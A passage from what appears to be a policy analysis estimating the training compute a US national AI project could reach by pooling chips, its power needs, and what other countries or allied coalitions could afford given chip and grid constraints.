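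They use two methods. The first starts with money. They suppose that the project spends $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of GDP as NASA at its Apollo-era peak, and then uses all the chips for one run of 100 days:

run size = spending on hardware × computing speed per dollar × length of run × share of peak speed achieved

Eighty percent of the money buys hardware. A dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second in the first year and 1.3 times as much in each later year. The chips achieve 40 percent of their peak speed, and using less precise arithmetic doubles their output. The result is 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

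The size of a training run is proportional to spending, so spending at the Manhattan Project's peak-year share of GDP, 0.4 percent, would give a run half as large, about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Both figures assume three years of spending at a peak-year share, a level the Manhattan Project reached in only one year. The assumed $732 billion totals 2.4 percent of GDP, about two and a half times the Manhattan Project's cumulative share.

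The second method starts with chips that companies would buy anyway. Berg and Ho value the AI hardware already in the United States in mid-2025 at about $99 billion and expect new purchases to average $230 billion a year. If the government pooled all of it, the project would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. They estimate that a 100-day run on these would reach 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Under the first method's assumptions about speed and precision, the same chips would reach only about 1.8 × 10²⁹, which is closer to their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹. The headline figure is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and 500 times the largest run known when they wrote.

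As of late 2026, the number of chips looks plausible. By Epoch AI's count, the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s in May. If the United States still hosts about three quarters of them, as it did in 2025, its stock would need to grow by 80 percent in 19 months to reach that number.

The power estimate is weaker. Berg and Ho calculate that the cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use and about six times the IT power of Colossus 2. They assume 40 percent utilization. If they mean that the chips draw 40 percent of their full power, the estimate is probably too low, because a chip can run far fewer calculations than its maximum and still draw most of its full power. At three quarters of full power, as in Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the cluster would need about 14 gigawatts.

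Berg and Ho expect chips to be a tighter limit than power. They note that companies planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and that generators for the cluster might cost only about $8 billion. Power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken around five years to build, but Berg and Ho think the government could shorten this by using the Defense Production Act to put its orders first. They also suggest it could requisition power from existing plants near the site.

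Berg and Ho's main result is that by the end of 2027 a national project could reach a scale that Epoch AI had expected around 2030. About a year of that gain would come just from pooling chips, since the largest developer at the time had only a fraction of the country's total. The money itself would add little because, as they point out, $244 billion a year was roughly what American companies were on course to spend on Nvidia's AI hardware. The government would contribute the power to take chips from many owners and use them together.

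The model leaves out several difficulties, most of which Berg and Ho list. A crisis over Taiwan might prompt such a project, but it would also cut the supply of chips. Extra demand could raise prices. Developers need time for smaller test runs before a very large one, and even GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more staff than its developers expected. The model also assumes political support. Pooling every chip in the country would stop the commercial services whose revenue now pays for them, and the calculation omits that cost. A government that did this for 100 days would have to compensate the owners or face them in court.

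### What 0.4 percent buys in eight countries

Most countries could not come close to funding such a project alone. The next table uses rounded 2025 GDP figures at market exchange rates, in line with International Monetary Fund estimates. The assumed cost per gigawatt of IT power is $38 billion, the estimated rate at Abilene.

| Country | GDP ($ trillion) | 0.4% of GDP ($ billion) | Gigawatts it would buy | Cost of one gigawatt as a share of GDP |
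|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30.8 | 123 | 3.2 | 0.12% |
| China | 19.4 | 78 | 2.0 | 0.20% |
| Germany | 5.0 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.76% |
| Japan | 4.3 | 17 | 0.5 | 0.88% |
| India | 4.1 | 16 | 0.4 | 0.93% |
| United Kingdom | 4.0 | 16 | 0.4 | 0.95% |
| France | 3.4 | 14 | 0.4 | 1.1% |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.57 | 2.3 | 0.06 | 6.7% |

Market exchange rates are the right ones to use here because chips make up most of the cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so cheap labor or land would save India little.

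If governments spent the share of national output that the Manhattan Project took in its peak year, only the United States and China could buy a one-gigawatt cluster with a single year's spending. Even the American sum would be less than the 2026 capital expenditure planned by Meta, the smallest spender of the four companies. Germany would spend $20 billion, about an eleventh of Amazon's plan.

A cluster takes more than a year to build, and a program can run for several. Spread over three years, a one-gigawatt cluster would cost Germany, Japan, India, the United Kingdom or France between 0.25 and 0.37 percent of GDP a year, so each could afford one for less than the Manhattan Project's peak share of US GDP. The cluster would be much smaller than the largest private sites by the time it opened, since many of those should reach 2 gigawatts or more in 2028.

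These budgets would cover more of a developer's spending on computing than of a cloud company's spending on construction. Anthropic's computing spending of $18.8 billion in nine months is about $25 billion a year. Germany, Japan, India and the United Kingdom could each have paid for two thirds to four fifths of that with 0.4 percent of GDP. They could not have covered the same share of Anthropic's commitments for the following year, which come to $69.8 billion. Matching an older model is much cheaper, and any of these countries, except perhaps the Emirates, could do it with money to spare.

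GDP is a poor guide to what the United Arab Emirates can afford. A one-gigawatt cluster would cost 6.7 percent of a year's output, but Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds manage well over a trillion dollars, far more than the country produces in a year. A state with large savings can pay for a cluster by selling other assets, without requiring its citizens to consume less now. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the Emirates and the United States as the most attractive places to build among ten countries.

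### Pooling among allies

If Germany, Japan, India, the United Kingdom and France each contributed 0.4 percent of GDP, together they would have about $83 billion a year. That would buy a little over 2 gigawatts and slightly exceed China's figure, but it would be well below what any of the four American companies spends.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a different idea, a "compute coalition" in which democracies would pool sites, power generation, capital markets and supply chains so that private companies can build faster in allied countries. Members would speed up approvals for each other's investments and agree on industrial policy for materials such as critical minerals and on common standards for reporting AI incidents. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments against spending scarce public money on energy subsidies or tax cuts for a lucrative industry. The coalition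 is meant to keep most of the buildout in democracies rather than to speed up the buildout as a whole.

This plan assumes private funding, which is reasonable on the evidence from 2026. It would give members influence over computing more than ownership of it. A country with data centers on its soil can tax and inspect them, and could shut them down in a dispute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this with the position of oil exporters, and think that even a single-digit percentage of world computing could give a country leverage. But they acknowledge that a host doesn't automatically control the models that a foreign company trains there, and that a model running locally soon falls behind without updates from its developer.

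A coalition that wanted its own frontier model would have to agree on where to build one large cluster, who could use the model, and for what. Countries that helped pay for the cluster without hosting it would have to trust the host in a crisis. Europe's experience with the gigafactories suggests that reaching agreement could take years, although allies might move faster under the pressure of a war or an arms race.

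### Where chips and power set the limit

China could afford a much larger AI program than it has the chips to run. Its AI chip production was only 1 to 4 percent of America's in 2025, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect 1 to 2 percent in 2026. US export controls restrict what it can buy abroad. China generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States and has enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make. More money would help it build chip factories over several years, but would not produce many more chips next year.

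In Europe and much of the United States, the reverse is true. Buyers can get advanced chips if they join the queue, but may not have the electricity to run them. A new data center can wait up to seven years for a grid connection in Germany or Northern Virginia, five to seven in the United Kingdom and up to ten in the Netherlands. Developers avoid the wait by generating electricity on site, usually with gas turbines. But GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, has sold its output through 2028, and large turbines from any maker take two to three years or more to arrive. These waits cast doubt on Berg and Ho's view that power would not delay a national project, unless the government took turbines that other customers had already ordered.

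A rich buyer can still get ahead of others by paying more. By the Carnegie model, opening a data center one year sooner would be worth paying double the usual American price for electricity. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, Anthropic normally books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but when demand exceeded its supply in the third quarter, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a much higher price than under its long contracts. Purchases like that mostly move existing chips from one user to another. Governments can give AI projects priority by decree, as officials in the Emirates do when they tell state-owned utilities to connect AI sites first.
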